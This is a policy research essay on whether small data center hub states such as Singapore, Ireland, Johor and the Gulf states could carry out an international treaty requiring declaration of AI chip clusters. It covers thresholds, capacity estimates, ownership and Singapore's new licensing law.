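# Can Small Data Center Hub States Carry Out a Compute Declaration Treaty?

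## What a compute declaration treaty would ask of host states

A compute declaration treaty would require states to report large groups of AI chips on their territory to an international body. The idea comes from arms control, where states often begin by telling one another what they have. Researchers have published several versions since 2024, mostly as part of wider plans to limit or supervise advanced AI development. No such treaty exists, so drafts and academic papers are the only guide to what one would require.

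The host state, where the chips are physically located, would have the duty to report them, whoever owns them. Companies have put a lot of data center capacity in places with small populations and small governments, such as Ireland, Singapore and the Gulf states. These are hub states, meaning host states whose data center capacity is large relative to their population, economy or power system. The Malaysian state of Johor is also a hub, though Malaysia's federal government would sign the treaty. Even if the United States and China carried out the treaty faithfully, it would have a gap wherever a hub could not or would not do the same.

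### Compute, chips and clusters

Compute is the processing power used to train and run AI systems. During training, computers adjust a model's internal numbers until it performs well. They then run the finished model to answer questions or do work. Both stages consist mostly of simple arithmetic in enormous quantities. AI chips, such as Nvidia's GPUs and Google's TPUs, are processors that do many of these calculations at once. Training a leading model on one chip would take too long to be useful, so companies network thousands of chips into a compute cluster that can work on one task.

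Treaty drafters care about chips because a government can count them. Chips are expensive, come from a few factories and need power and cooling, whereas anyone can copy code and data onto a drive.

States need a common unit for counting compute, since a new chip may do the work of several old ones. The usual unit is the H100-equivalent, named after an Nvidia data center chip. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) defines it as 990 trillion floating-point operations per second at 16-bit precision. A floating-point operation, or FLOP, is a single step of arithmetic such as an addition or a multiplication. A chip with twice that speed counts as two H100-equivalents. The unit ignores memory, which also affects how useful a chip is for training, but Scher and colleagues accept this because they think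 speed matters more.

The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues does not require owners to declare clusters of up to 16 H100-equivalents. The threshold can be explained by comparing a cluster's speed, measured in FLOP per second, with the total computation in a training run, measured in FLOP. Sixteen H100s at full speed perform about 1.6 × 10^16 FLOP per second. At that rate, they would take about a week to reach 10^22 FLOP, the level at which the draft subjects a training run to monitoring. They would take about two years to reach 10^24 FLOP, the level at which it prohibits the run, and longer in practice because real clusters do not run at full speed. An owner who stays below the threshold can therefore do little that the treaty forbids, unless several such owners pool their chips.

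### One declaration, step by step

Suppose a cloud company runs 500 servers, each with eight H100s, in a rented hall in a hub state. The company has 4,000 H100-equivalents, 250 times the threshold in the draft agreement.

The operating company first counts its chips for the register in the draft, which lists their location, type and quantity, any serial numbers, and the network links between them. Broken chips stay on the register until the international body certifies their destruction, so the company cannot write off a working chip as scrap.

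The register, as Scher and colleagues have drafted it, lacks an entry for the owner. In a rented hall, the landlord, the company that runs the servers and the customer who hires the computing time may be three different firms. The landlord may know how much electricity each tenant uses but nothing about what is in the racks. A workable national law would have to specify which firm reports, and would probably also require information about the others.

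The declaration then goes to the national authority, the government body that collects declarations and deals with the international body. Its officials can check the count against distributors' sales records, question technicians who build data centers, or visit the hall. They combine all the declarations into one national register. Under the draft, the first register is due within 120 days of the treaty's entry into force, with updates at least every 90 days after that. Each planned transfer of chips, even inside the country, needs 14 days' notice and the international body's approval. For a hub that receives new servers every week, handling the transfers could easily be more work than maintaining the register.

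Analysts at the international body, which the draft calls the Coalition Technical Body, compare the register with evidence from other sources. Scher and colleagues list manufacturers' sales records, satellite and aerial images, electricity data, interviews and states' own intelligence. If a supplier's records show 5,000 chips going to the company and the register lists 4,000, someone has to explain the missing 1,000. The company may have resold them, or the national authority may have missed a second building.

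If another party is not satisfied with the explanation, it can request a challenge inspection, which is a visit to a suspected site at short notice. Under the draft, an Executive Council decides whether to approve the request. The Council's initial members are the United States and China, and both must agree. The host state then has 24 hours to open the site. It has a say in the choice of inspectors and does not have to accept more than 20 challenge inspections a year.

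A register that matches the sales records is still weak evidence about chips missing from both. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) gives inspectors two separate tasks. They must confirm that operators use their declared compute as they claim, and that nobody is using undeclared compute, whether in a hidden data center or in idle-looking parts of a known one. Of the methods the paper examines, those built into or attached to chips still need substantial research, while whistleblower programs, staff interviews and national intelligence work could start with relatively little preparation. An early regime would therefore rely on people, many of whom would live and work in the host state, where local law determines whether an employee can safely talk to a foreign inspector.

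### What the main proposals would have states declare

The draft by Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American nonprofit, is the most detailed and the most demanding. It aims to halt progress toward superintelligence, meaning AI that far exceeds human ability, and the register exists to make that halt verifiable. Besides filing a list, a host state would have to move every cluster above the threshold into declared facilities and accept continuous monitoring there, possibly with resident inspectors and tamper-proof cameras. It would also have to accept that the international body passes everything it receives, unfiltered, to the United States and China.

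Scher and colleagues also describe a gentler route, which they call hypothetical. The United States and China would first exchange confidential yearly disclosures about their most consequential AI systems, including the location and capacity of data centers. Other countries would then voluntarily report how many data centers and large models they have above agreed thresholds. That stage is close to a plain declaration regime, and a small government seems much more likely to be able to manage it.

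*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) proposes a different design that starts from domestic regulation. At the time, a US executive order required companies to notify the government of large data centers and very large training runs. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. Belfield would build on such notices by having the largest data centers send auditors regular, anonymized usage reports. In one version, the auditor sends a cryptographic challenge to randomly chosen chips, and a late response may mean that a chip is busy with an unreported training run. The auditor learns whether the chip is in use but not what it is computing. Later, regulators could inspect the data centers to check whether the chips match the reports.

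Belfield also proposes an international agency to monitor these national systems and an agreement on chips. The chip agreement would start with unique identifiers and a registry, then add chain-of-custody records and random audits. States without a certified national system could not import the most advanced chips. Under Belfield's plan, a host state would therefore need a working regulator before those chips arrive, whereas the draft agreement gives it 120 days to find the chips already in the country.

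Both designs include a register of chips, whereas much other writing on the subject focuses on tracking data centers. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, argue for tracking chips from the factory onward, mainly because a state could cheat without building anything conspicuous. Engineers are getting better at distributed training, in which separate sites work on one model. A project that needs 100,000 H100s could spread them over 20 sites of 5,000 chips. Each site would draw about 6 megawatts, roughly as much as 5,500 American homes. A determined state could afford this even if splitting the project raised its cost by 30 percent.

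Scher and Thiergart add that most data centers have little to do with AI. They cite a 2024 estimate that more than 80 percent of the industry's power went to other work, so a list of data centers would include banks' servers and governments' classified networks for no benefit. Chips, meanwhile, come from fewer than 20 fabrication plants. They conclude that it would be best to monitor both chips and data centers, but that monitoring data centers alone may be enough where the potential cheater is a company rather than a state.

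Starting the count at the factory would help a hub state. The exporting countries would do part of the work, and the national authority would receive a list of the chips that should be on its soil instead of having to find them itself. Factory records show who bought a chip, but only a check in the host state can establish whether it is still in the data hall two years later.

### From chips to megawatts

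Governments and market analysts usually describe data centers in megawatts, not chips, so estimating how much a hub would have to declare requires converting megawatts to chips. The relevant figure is critical IT load, the maximum power that a data center's design allows for its computing equipment, excluding cooling.

An H100 chip draws about 700 watts by itself. The processors, memory, fans and network equipment around it add to that, so it is reasonable to assume a total of 1.3 kilowatts of IT power per chip. At that rate, sixteen H100s draw about 21 kilowatts, and a site with 10 megawatts of critical IT load could hold about 7,700 of them if it held nothing else.

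Published estimates differ. Scher and Thiergart's figure of 6 megawatts for 5,000 chips is 1.2 kilowatts each, which would put about 8,300 chips in the same 10-megawatt site. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026), a comparison of eight treaty and verification proposals, uses 10 megawatts for 10,000 chips. These differences are small compared with the effect of newer chips. Scher and Thiergart cite a trend in which performance per watt rises about 1.6-fold a year. With chips one year further along that trend, the site would hold the equivalent of about 12,300 H100s. After three years it would hold about 31,500, and the 16-unit threshold would fall from 21 kilowatts to about 5. Individual chips depart from the trend, and a building's power supply doesn't reveal its mix of old and new chips. Power capacity therefore gives only a rough ceiling on a country's compute, and a declaration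 has to list the chips themselves.

The same arithmetic can convert the different proposals' thresholds to one scale. Koopmanschap and Barten found that only four of the eight proposals set any compute threshold. Three of those four set one for the speed of a cluster: the draft agreement, *A Narrow Path* (2025) by Miotti and colleagues, and Aguirre's *Keep the Future Human* (2025). The last two call for licenses instead of a register, but applying for a license also reveals the cluster. The table assumes that all three count operations at 16-bit precision.

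| Proposal | Oversight begins above | In H100-equivalents | IT power at 1.3 kW each |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scher and colleagues | 16 H100-equivalents | 16 | 21 kilowatts |
| Miotti and colleagues | 10^17 FLOP per second | about 100 | about 130 kilowatts |
| Aguirre | 10^18 FLOP per second | about 1,000 | about 1.3 megawatts |

The choice of threshold would determine how much work a national authority has to do. Three eight-chip H100 servers in one building exceed the lowest threshold, as does a single 72-chip Nvidia GB200 system. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, which a university department or a mid-sized company can afford. Koopmanschap and Barten cite a 2023 estimate of 335 to 1,325 data centers worldwide above 10 megawatts, against 10,000 to 30,000 above 0.1 megawatts. Those counts include every kind of data center, and most probably had few or no AI chips. They still suggest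 that an authority with a high threshold would have few enough operators to know each one, while an authority with a threshold of 16 would have to process declarations in bulk, somewhat as a tax office does.

### Where diplomacy stands in December 2026

Governments have talked a good deal this autumn about making AI developers disclose risks. They have said much less about hardware.

The text with the most signatures is the Élysée's *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026), which the French presidency released on November 9. Developers who sign promise to disclose their models' capabilities, limitations and known risks, and to have mechanisms for shutting a model down. The signatories name verification among their urgent priorities, but no clause requires anyone to report chips, clusters or data centers. Nine governments and nine companies signed, according to the Dutch government's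 copy, Government.nl's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026). Bahrain is the only Gulf state among them, and Ireland, Singapore, Malaysia, the United States and China did not sign. The French group CeSIA thinks the call is too weak, as Stanciuc (2026) reported in *AI firms sign Macron’s Paris Call*.

Britain wants to go further during its G20 presidency in 2027. The Prime Minister's Office, in *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026), announced on November 30 that it would seek a "Manchester Compact" around four guardrails. One is that developers tell governments and the public about risks and report incidents quickly, and another is that independent experts can check how developers manage those risks. None of the four mentions chips or clusters. The announcement does mention data centers, in connection with a British cybersecurity bill that would cover them.

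UN Secretary-General António Guterres called on November 23 for a global framework on AI risks within a year, with independent oversight, according to Al Jazeera's *UN chief calls for world to agree on AI oversight within a year* (2026). Governments have not yet written that framework, so it is too early to say whether it will cover hardware. A duty to declare compute could in principle be added to the Compact or the UN framework, but for now neither includes one. Scher and colleagues concede that their own draft lacks political will.

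### Why so much depends on the host state

Outsiders can detect large clusters without anyone's permission. Satellite images reliably show data centers above about 10 megawatts, which Koopmanschap and Barten equate with 10,000 H100-equivalents, because their cooling equipment is unusually large for the size of the building. A cluster of 1,000 H100-equivalents has cooling units like those of a hospital or supermarket, and a cluster of 100 fits in a 12-meter container. One program for detecting data centers in satellite images found every site above 10 megawatts in its test but missed all the smaller ones, though there were only four of those. The 10,000 H100-equivalents that a satellite can detect is more than 600 times the draft agreement's threshold of 16. For clusters between those two sizes, the best evidence is in electricity bills, customs files, building permits and company accounts,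 and most of it belongs to the host state or to firms under its law.

Only the host state can lawfully compel a private firm on its soil to hand over records, fine the firm for a false count and admit foreign inspectors to the building. Treaties normally need domestic legislation for this. The United States, for example, passed a law in 1998 to carry out the chemical weapons treaty. Other governments can still put pressure on operators. The United States can order an American company to report on its data centers abroad, and chip-exporting countries can cut off supplies to a state that does not cooperate, as both Belfield and Scher and colleagues propose. Both kinds of pressure are strong, and the second may be decisive for a hub whose economy depends on imported chips. But they act on the parent company and on future shipments, so they do not reach a locally owned operator that already has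 its chips, and they do not give inspectors access to the building.

The same control could make a hub state unusually useful. Scher and colleagues mention, but do not adopt in their draft, the option of placing important AI infrastructure in third countries, which could confiscate or destroy it if its owner's government left the treaty. Scher and Thiergart point out that concentrating compute makes monitoring easier because fewer governments have to take part. But if a few small states hosted a large share of the world's chips, a single national authority with too few staff or no legal power to ask questions could leave more compute unaccounted for than dozens of countries with hardly any chips.

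## Which states are small data center hubs

Some places count as data center hubs because of what they host today, and others mostly because of what they have announced. Two ratios help tell them apart. The first is megawatts of running data center capacity per million people, which roughly indicates how much there is to supervise for each person who could supervise it. The second is data centers' share of national electricity use. *Gulf States Retain Advantages in the AI Race Despite War* (Alexander, 2026) cites an International Energy Agency estimate that data centers used about 1.5 percent of the world's electricity in 2024, so a country far above that level hosts an unusually large amount of data center capacity for its electricity use.

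### What is running today

Ireland has the best figures on data center electricity use. Its Central Statistics Office (CSO) reports that data centers used 7,663 gigawatt-hours in 2025, or 23 percent of metered electricity, up from 5 percent in 2015. They accounted for about three-quarters of the growth in the country's electricity use over that decade. The CSO has to identify data centers partly by searching for the names of known operators, so it may miss some small ones.

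7,663 gigawatt-hours over the year is an average draw of about 875 megawatts, including cooling. Capacity is higher, since few data centers run at full power all the time. The research group Epoch AI estimates that large AI data centers typically draw 60 to 80 percent of their capacity. If that held for Ireland, its data centers could draw between 1,100 and 1,450 megawatts at full load.

Singapore has more than 1,600 megawatts of data center capacity, according to the digital ministry MDDI's statement *New Digital Infrastructure Bill To Strengthen The Foundations For Singapore's Digital Economy* (2026). The country has about 70 data centers, so they average about 23 megawatts each. The property consultancy Knight Frank gives a lower figure of 1,118 megawatts, cited in TechRepublic's *Malaysia Data Center Growth Surges as Johor Capacity Tightens* (2026). Knight Frank counts IT power. If the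 ministry's figure also includes cooling, that would explain most of the difference, but this is a guess.

Johor, the Malaysian state bordering Singapore, had almost no data centers in 2020. By 2024 it had 12, with 397 megawatts of capacity, according to the *Annual Consultation Report Malaysia 2026* (2026) from AMRO, which monitors East and Southeast Asian economies. Singapore's pause on new data centers from 2019 to 2022 helped push construction to Johor. Knight Frank now puts Johor's capacity at 1,110 megawatts, about the same as its figure for Singapore.

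AMRO estimates Malaysia's total data center capacity at 860 to 1,000 megawatts at the end of 2025. The property firm JLL puts it at 1,025 megawatts, according to NewPages' *Malaysia's data center capacity set to double by end-2026* (2026). Both totals are lower than Knight Frank's figure for Johor alone, probably because Knight Frank's is newer.

The UAE's data center capacity is harder to determine. In October 2025, the chief technology officer of Khazna, the country's largest operator, announced that the company had reached 650 megawatts of "operational" capacity. But Zawya's *Khazna Data Centres hits 650MW operational capacity in UAE* (2025) breaks this down into 250 megawatts in use and 400 under construction. In the same month, S&P Global (2025) put Khazna's operating capacity at more than 360 megawatts.

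The news service EnterpriseAM reports that Khazna has 74 percent of the Emirati market, which would put the national total between 340 and 490 megawatts. It also reports that Khazna's chief executive expects national capacity to double to 850 megawatts by 2029, which implies about 425 megawatts now, near the middle of that range.

Saudi Arabia had 467 megawatts of data center capacity in the first quarter of 2026, up from 68 in 2021, according to its communications ministry's *Saudi Arabia Reshapes the Future of the Digital Economy* (MCIT, 2026). S&P Global's estimate for early 2025 was much lower, at 222 megawatts of IT power, compared with the ministry's figure of 440 for that year. Fast construction during 2025 could explain part of the difference.

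Qatar's figure is the weakest. Alexander cites an industry count of about 1,000 megawatts in the six Gulf monarchies at the end of 2024. Qatar had 10 percent of that, or about 100 megawatts, including sites still under construction.

### How the ranking changes with the measure

The table uses rounded populations: 6.1 million for Singapore, 4.2 million for Johor, 5.5 million for Ireland, 11 million for the UAE, 3 million for Qatar, 34 million for Malaysia and 35 million for Saudi Arabia.

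| Host | Megawatts | Megawatts per million people | Share of electricity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Singapore | 1,600 (2026) | 260 | 7% (around 2019) |
| Johor | 1,110 (2026) | 260 | no figure |
| Ireland | 875 (2025, average draw) | 160 | 23% (2025) |
| UAE | about 425 (2025) | about 40 | about 2% |
| Qatar | up to 100 (2024) | up to 33 | no figure |
| Malaysia, with Johor | about 1,000 (end of 2025) | 30 | no figure |
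| Saudi Arabia | 467 (early 2026) | 13 | about 1% |

Some of these figures measure IT power, some may include cooling, and Ireland's is average use, so small differences between rows are not very informative. The electricity shares also vary in quality. Singapore's, for example, comes from Fortune (2025) and describes the period around the 2019 pause.

The Saudi share assumes that 467 megawatts run all year. It compares them with the 160.5 terawatt-hours the grid delivered in the first half of 2025, according to a newswire release, IT Business Net's *Gigawatts Are Announced. Megawatts Must Be Energized* (2026). For the UAE, Zanon (2026) writes in *UAE's AI power advantage faces its biggest test yet* that the planned 5,000-megawatt campus could use as much power as a quarter of current demand. This implies that current demand is about 20,000 megawatts, so the UAE's share, at 425 megawatts,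 is 2 percent.

Malaysia ranks second among the states by total megawatts, and Saudi Arabia ranks above the UAE, but Malaysia and Saudi Arabia drop to the bottom when capacity is measured per person. Ireland moves ahead of Singapore when the states are ranked by data centers' share of electricity use, though a current figure for Singapore might narrow the gap.

The electricity measure also makes the Gulf states look like smaller hubs. On the figures above, the UAE uses more than two and a half times as much electricity per person as Ireland, so the same data centers would use a much smaller share of its electricity. Population is the better denominator for a treaty, because using more electricity for air conditioning and aluminum smelting doesn't help a government inspect data centers. The electricity share is more useful for judging how much political attention data centers already get.

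No treaty draft sets a cut-off for hub states. A cut-off of 100 megawatts of data center capacity per million people would fall in the wide gap between Ireland and the UAE. Ireland and Singapore are clearly above it, and data centers in both countries use several times the world average share of electricity. The Gulf states are not hubs by this test, at least not yet. Alexander cites an estimate that the United States had around 15,000 megawatts of AI compute at the start of 2026. That is about 44 megawatts per million people, slightly more than the UAE's figure for all data centers.

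The American figure also shows a limit of the ratio, which measures data center capacity relative to population but not the size of the government. With ordinary data centers included, the United States might well pass 100 megawatts per million people, even though it is not a small hub.

### What governments and companies have announced

The case for treating the Gulf states as hubs depends on planned capacity. In May 2025 the American and Emirati presidents unveiled a planned 5,000-megawatt AI campus in Abu Dhabi, starting with 1,000 megawatts, according to the U.S. Department of Commerce's *UAE and US Presidents attend the unveiling of Phase 1* (2025). The first part is Stargate UAE, which the Emirati AI company G42 is building with OpenAI, Oracle and other partners. The full campus would bring the UAE to about 490 megawatts per million people, nearly twice Singapore's figure.

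None of Stargate UAE was running in mid-November 2026, according to Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate UAE*. Epoch expected the first 200 megawatts that month and the full 1,000 around January 2028. However, its latest satellite image of the site was a year old, and a comparable Khazna data center in Ajman has been delayed by more than a year.

The war with Iran has also changed the plan. *UAE revises AI data center plan after Iranian attacks, sources say* (2026), a Reuters story in The Straits Times, reported that Iranian attacks in March damaged two Amazon data centers in the UAE and one in Bahrain. Its sources say officials now expect to spread the later phases over several sites and may build some underground. G42 says work is progressing as planned. If the sources are right, inspectors would have more sites to visit and would learn less from satellite images, so a declaration regime would depend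 even more on what the UAE chose to report.

Saudi Arabia's main data center builder is Humain, a state-owned AI company. It aims for 1,900 megawatts by 2030 and about 6,000 by 2034, according to Informa Connect (2026), though other sources give 6,600 for 2034. Humain's 2030 goal is 27 percent above the government's national target of 1,500 megawatts, according to IT Business Net. Two Humain sites of about 100 megawatts each were due to open in the second quarter of 2026, but it is unclear whether they did. Adding 1,900 megawatts to current capacity would still leave Saudi Arabia below 70 megawatts per million people. At 6,600 megawatts, it would have about 190 per million.

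In Qatar, the state company Qai and the investment firm Brookfield announced a $20 billion joint venture in December 2025. Alexander infers several thousand megawatts from that sum, but this estimate seems too high. Epoch AI's *Methodology* puts the full cost of an AI data center, including chips, at about $38 billion per 1,000 megawatts of IT power. At that price, $20 billion would buy a little over 500 megawatts, which would still be enough for Qatar to pass the cut-off.

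Johor's growth is much more certain, because much of it is already being built. JLL counts 1,500 megawatts under construction in Johor, with another 4,000 planned across Malaysia. Knight Frank puts the pipeline for Johor alone at 8,542 megawatts, which must include many projects that will open late or not at all. AMRO expects only 3,000 to 4,000 megawatts in all of Malaysia by 2029.

Power contracts are also a poor guide to what has been installed. In December 2024, 38 Malaysian projects had electricity supply agreements for up to 5,900 megawatts, but data centers were using only 405 megawatts, or about 7 percent. A national authority that relied on announcements or power contracts would therefore spend much of its time looking for chips that had not arrived.

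### How much of the capacity is for AI

Only AI chips would have to be declared. The International Energy Agency estimates that AI accounted for about one-fifth of data center electricity use in 2024. JLL attributes about 20 percent of world data center capacity in 2025 to AI and expects that share to reach nearly 50 percent by 2030.

The CSO does not separate AI from other uses, but the timing suggests much of Ireland's load is ordinary cloud computing. ChatGPT came out only at the end of 2022, a year in which Irish data centers already used 5,273 gigawatt-hours, more than two-thirds of the 2025 figure. Singapore also built much of its capacity before the AI boom, for services such as banking and online shopping. Older buildings can take new servers, though not always easily. According to JLL, a rack of new AI servers can need more than 130 kilowatts, while racks needed about 10 five or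 six years ago.

If one-fifth of Ireland's 875 megawatts and of Singapore's 1,118 went to H100s, at the 1.3 kilowatts per chip used earlier, Ireland would have about 135,000 of them and Singapore about 170,000. The true numbers could easily be half or double that.

One campus in Johor probably has more than both together. Epoch AI's *DayOne Nusajaya* estimates that the site, built by the Singapore-based company DayOne, has 584,000 H100-equivalents and 473 megawatts of IT power. Epoch measures chips at 8-bit precision and the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues uses 16-bit, but the two methods give about the same result for recent Nvidia chips. Epoch ranked the campus fifth in the world by IT power in an earlier version of its list.

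The latest increase in that estimate is a projection. Images from early April 2026 showed the last four buildings almost finished, and Epoch assumed they would be in full use six months later. Without those four buildings, the estimate is 282,000 H100-equivalents and 240 megawatts.

Newer chips account for much of the growth in computing capacity at Nusajaya. According to Epoch's figures, the first 50 megawatts supported about 680 H100-equivalents per megawatt, and the next 190 supported about 1,300 per megawatt.

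There is no reliable count of AI chips by host state. Epoch's directory covers 99 sites with 15,700 megawatts of IT power, and Epoch estimates that they hold 46 percent of the world's AI compute (range 30 to 79 percent). Most of the sites are in the United States. Epoch leaves out most data centers that opened before 2024 and says it misses many below 100 megawatts. This is a serious gap for Ireland and Singapore, where AI chips may sit in a few halls of a mixed-use data center. Their absence from Epoch's short list of examples abroad is therefore weak evidence of how many chips they have.

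Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* counts chips by owner rather than by location, so an American firm's chips in Dublin would count under the firm's name. Import records are also a poor guide to how many chips are in Malaysia. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* describes trade data consistent with more than $3 billion of chips passing through the country to China.

Some published rankings are wrong. TRG Datacenters' *The World's Top AI Superpowers in 2025* (2025) gives the UAE 23.1 million H100-equivalents from 188,000 chips, so each chip would have to match 123 H100s. Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* put the total delivered worldwide at roughly 15 million H100-equivalents. TRG also credits the UAE with 6,400 megawatts, about 15 times the capacity that was running, so it probably counted planned sites. The National took the ranking seriously in *UAE and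 Saudi Arabia among world's top three AI superpowers, analysis finds* (2025).

### Who owns the clusters

American companies, including Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft, own most of the large data centers in Ireland. The Irish government would therefore mainly be asking foreign firms about their own buildings and chips.

In the Gulf, the state often owns the data center companies it would have to check. G42 and the Abu Dhabi investment company MGX own Khazna, which runs most of the UAE's data centers. Sheikh Tahnoun bin Zayed al Nahyan, the UAE's national security adviser and the president's brother, controls G42. Humain belongs to Saudi Arabia's sovereign wealth fund, and Qai belongs to Qatar's. These governments could probably get a chip count easily. But an official who thought the count was wrong would have to challenge a company controlled by the state or by one of its most powerful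 people.

A state that owns a data center building may not own or use the chips inside it. In the UAE, Amazon and Microsoft rent space from local companies, according to the market analyst Barakat (2025). Epoch thinks G42 will probably own the chips at Stargate UAE and OpenAI will use them.

Johor and the rest of Malaysia have the most mixed ownership. *OpenAI Expands in Malaysia* (Gonzales, 2026) describes a deal in which OpenAI will use two planned Malaysian data centers run by the Australian company Firmus. Nusajaya is one of the largest AI sites in the world and is visible from space, but while its operator is known, Epoch lists the chip owner as unknown. The draft treaty's register would not identify the owner either, because it has no entry for one.

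### Hard cases and what matters for a treaty

A national ratio can mislead when most of a country's data centers are in one place, as in Malaysia. At 30 megawatts per million people, Malaysia is not a hub state. Its federal government serves 34 million people, so it has many more officials to draw on than Ireland or Singapore. But the state of Johor had about 80 percent of the country's data center capacity in 2024, so much of the practical knowledge that the federal government would need for its declaration would be there. TechRepublic cites a forecast that data centers could take about 40 percent of Johor's electricity by 2035. If Malaysia reaches AMRO's forecast for 2029, it will have 90 to 120 megawatts per million people nationally, close to the cut-off for a hub state.

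Saudi Arabia has about as many people as Malaysia and a modest amount of running capacity, so it is neither small nor a hub today. It belongs in the comparison because of state ownership and Humain's plans. The UAE will be a better fit for the term "small hub" once Stargate UAE opens, since adding 1,000 megawatts to the present 425 would give it about 130 megawatts per million people.

Population is only a proxy for the size of a state's administration, which matters more for a treaty. The amount of work also depends on the number of sites and operators. In 2024 the Klang Valley, the area around Kuala Lumpur, had 37 data centers with a total capacity of 107 megawatts, while Johor had 12 with almost four times that capacity. If all of them held AI chips, Johor would be easier to check because it has fewer sites.

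Hosting data centers gives a small country few experts to recruit. AMRO estimates that a typical site has 30 to 50 permanent jobs, so Johor's 12 data centers would have employed about 600 people at most.

Foreign ownership changes where an authority gets its information. An Irish regulator could check an operator's answer against what the parent company tells the American government, if the two governments agreed to share that information. For a state-owned Gulf operator, the nearest equivalent would be the records of its American chip supplier or tenant.

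Growth may be the hardest of these features to handle. Irish data centers' electricity use rose 31 percent in 2022, 20 percent in 2023 and 10 percent in 2025, so an Irish register would go out of date fairly slowly. But Johor's capacity nearly tripled in about two years. If Epoch's projection for Nusajaya is right, a register accurate in April 2026 would miss more than half of that campus's compute by October.

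## Legal power to make operators declare

A treaty binds the states that join it, but it doesn't by itself oblige a company in Dublin or Johor Bahru to hand over a list of its servers. A state needs implementing legislation to require that, meaning domestic law that turns its treaty duty into a duty on private persons.

To carry out a treaty duty, a state needs legal power, information, staff, expertise and independence, which together make up its implementation capacity. Without a statute that requires operators to declare their compute, officials can still ask, and many large operators would probably answer. But the companies most likely to refuse are those with something to hide, so a voluntary register would tend to miss the companies it most needs to cover.

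Whether a law is strong enough depends on who has to register, what officials can demand, whether they may enter data centers, and whom the law exempts. The hubs' existing laws regulate data centers to manage electricity supply, keep online services reliable or control exports. None was written to count AI chips, but a declaration regime could use some of the powers these laws grant.

### Singapore licenses the building

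Singapore's Parliament passed the Digital Infrastructure Bill on October 7, 2026, 29 days after the digital ministry introduced it. Until then the government had relied on voluntary guidelines. Tan Kiat How, a senior minister of state, told Parliament that the guidelines had raised standards but could not ensure consistent results, according to AsiaOne's *Digital Infrastructure Bill gives businesses certainty for long-term investments* (2026). Under the new law, the communications regulator, IMDA, decides who may run a large data center, a role Tan described as "gatekeeper."

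Operators of data centers with a critical IT load of at least 3 megawatts will need a data center license, which mainly concerns energy efficiency. Data centers of at least 10 megawatts that serve outside customers will also need a security and resilience license. So will cloud companies that earn at least S$100 million a year from users in Singapore, averaged over three years.

About two-thirds of Singapore's roughly 70 data centers cross one of the thresholds for the security license, according to Lee (2026), in *Major data centres, cloud providers could be fined up to $1m*. Lee also reports that the official national capacity of 1,600 megawatts includes 200 megawatts that the government awarded to four operators in August. Those 200 megawatts are presumably not running yet, which would put running capacity closer to 1,400 megawatts. That is about 230 megawatts per million people, still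 far above the cutoff for hub states.

At 1.3 kilowatts per chip, 3 megawatts can power about 2,300 H100s. That is over 140 times the 16 that the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues lets an owner keep undeclared, and more than twice Aguirre's higher threshold. Newer chips widen the gap, since a 3-megawatt hall would hold about 3,900 H100-equivalents at the density of the latest buildings at the Nusajaya campus in Johor.

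The gap may matter less than these ratios suggest, because the license depends on the size of the building, not the cluster. Even a single rack of AI servers in a 20-megawatt data center is inside a licensed site. If the 23 or so data centers without a security license were all just under 3 megawatts, together they would have about 70 megawatts, or 5 percent of running capacity. That would still be enough for 53,000 H100s. The official count of 70 data centers also probably leaves out server rooms in offices and laboratories, where 21 kilowatts of AI servers could easily fit.

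The bigger problem is that very little of what IMDA can demand concerns the computers. Applicants for a data center license have to show their experience and the building's energy and water efficiency, and IMDA may also consider where the power comes from. Holders of the security license have to plan for disasters and report cyberattacks and outages.

The government deliberately left out customers' computers. MDDI's *Public Consultation on the Digital Infrastructure Bill* (2026) confirms that in a data center that rents out space, the requirements will not cover customers' equipment that the operator doesn't control. This limit is reasonable for a law about fires and power cuts, but that equipment is what a compute declaration is meant to cover.

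The servers of the cloud company described earlier, with 4,000 H100s in a rented hall, would draw about 5.2 megawatts, so its landlord would need at least the data center license. The cloud company itself would need a license only if it earned enough from users in Singapore. It would have no such revenue if it sold all its computing time to customers in Japan or the United States. IMDA would then regulate the landlord, who doesn't know what is in the racks, and IMDA might have no dealings with the cloud company, which does know.

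Data center operators made a similar complaint during the consultation. They told MDDI that they know little about their customers' servers or when customers plan to replace them, so they could not take responsibility for how efficiently the servers use power. The ministry agreed not to set efficiency rules for IT equipment initially, and only encourages operators to ask their customers.

But the law lets IMDA introduce such rules later, after consulting the industry. To enforce them, IMDA would probably need to know the types and ages of the equipment at each site, which is a large part of a chip register. Such rules may be the shortest route from the present law to a compute declaration. The obvious weakness is that a company could challenge an energy rule in court if the rule's real purpose was to carry out a security treaty.

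Licensees also have to notify IMDA of ownership changes that meet a 5 percent threshold. Several companies wanted a higher threshold, because a passive investor with 5 percent of the shares may have no influence. MDDI kept the 5 percent figure, saying that regulators of finance, telecommunications and energy commonly use it. A national authority could learn from these notices who owns a licensed company, but not who owns the chips in a rented hall.

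The law gives IMDA's enforcement officers powers to investigate, and IMDA can issue directions and suspend licenses. These powers exist to enforce the law's own requirements. A company with 1,000 undeclared chips in an efficient, well-secured building would not be breaking any of those requirements, so an officer probably could not enter to look for the chips. An inspector from an international body would have no right of entry.

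The exemptions also suit a law about reliable services better than a treaty. According to MDDI, data centers that a company uses only for itself do not need the security license, whatever their size. They do need the energy license from 3 megawatts upward. An AI company that trained models in its own data center could therefore avoid the security license, which is the stricter of the two. The July draft also had exemptions for government and university sites. Universities run AI clusters, and other parties to a treaty would worry most about clusters hidden by a government.

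The maximum penalty for breaking the security and continuity requirements is S$1 million or 10 percent of a company's annual turnover in Singapore, whichever is higher. This is a serious threat to a large cloud provider with local customers, but a company with no local customers would face at most S$1 million, roughly the price of 25 H100s. Losing its license would hurt such a company much more, if it needed one.

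IMDA can also take promises that an operator made to win scarce capacity for a new site and turn them into license conditions. When an operator seems to have broken one, IMDA will work with the Economic Development Board, the national investment agency. The government could probably make a yearly chip count one of the promises in its next round of awards, but such conditions generally do not apply to existing data centers.

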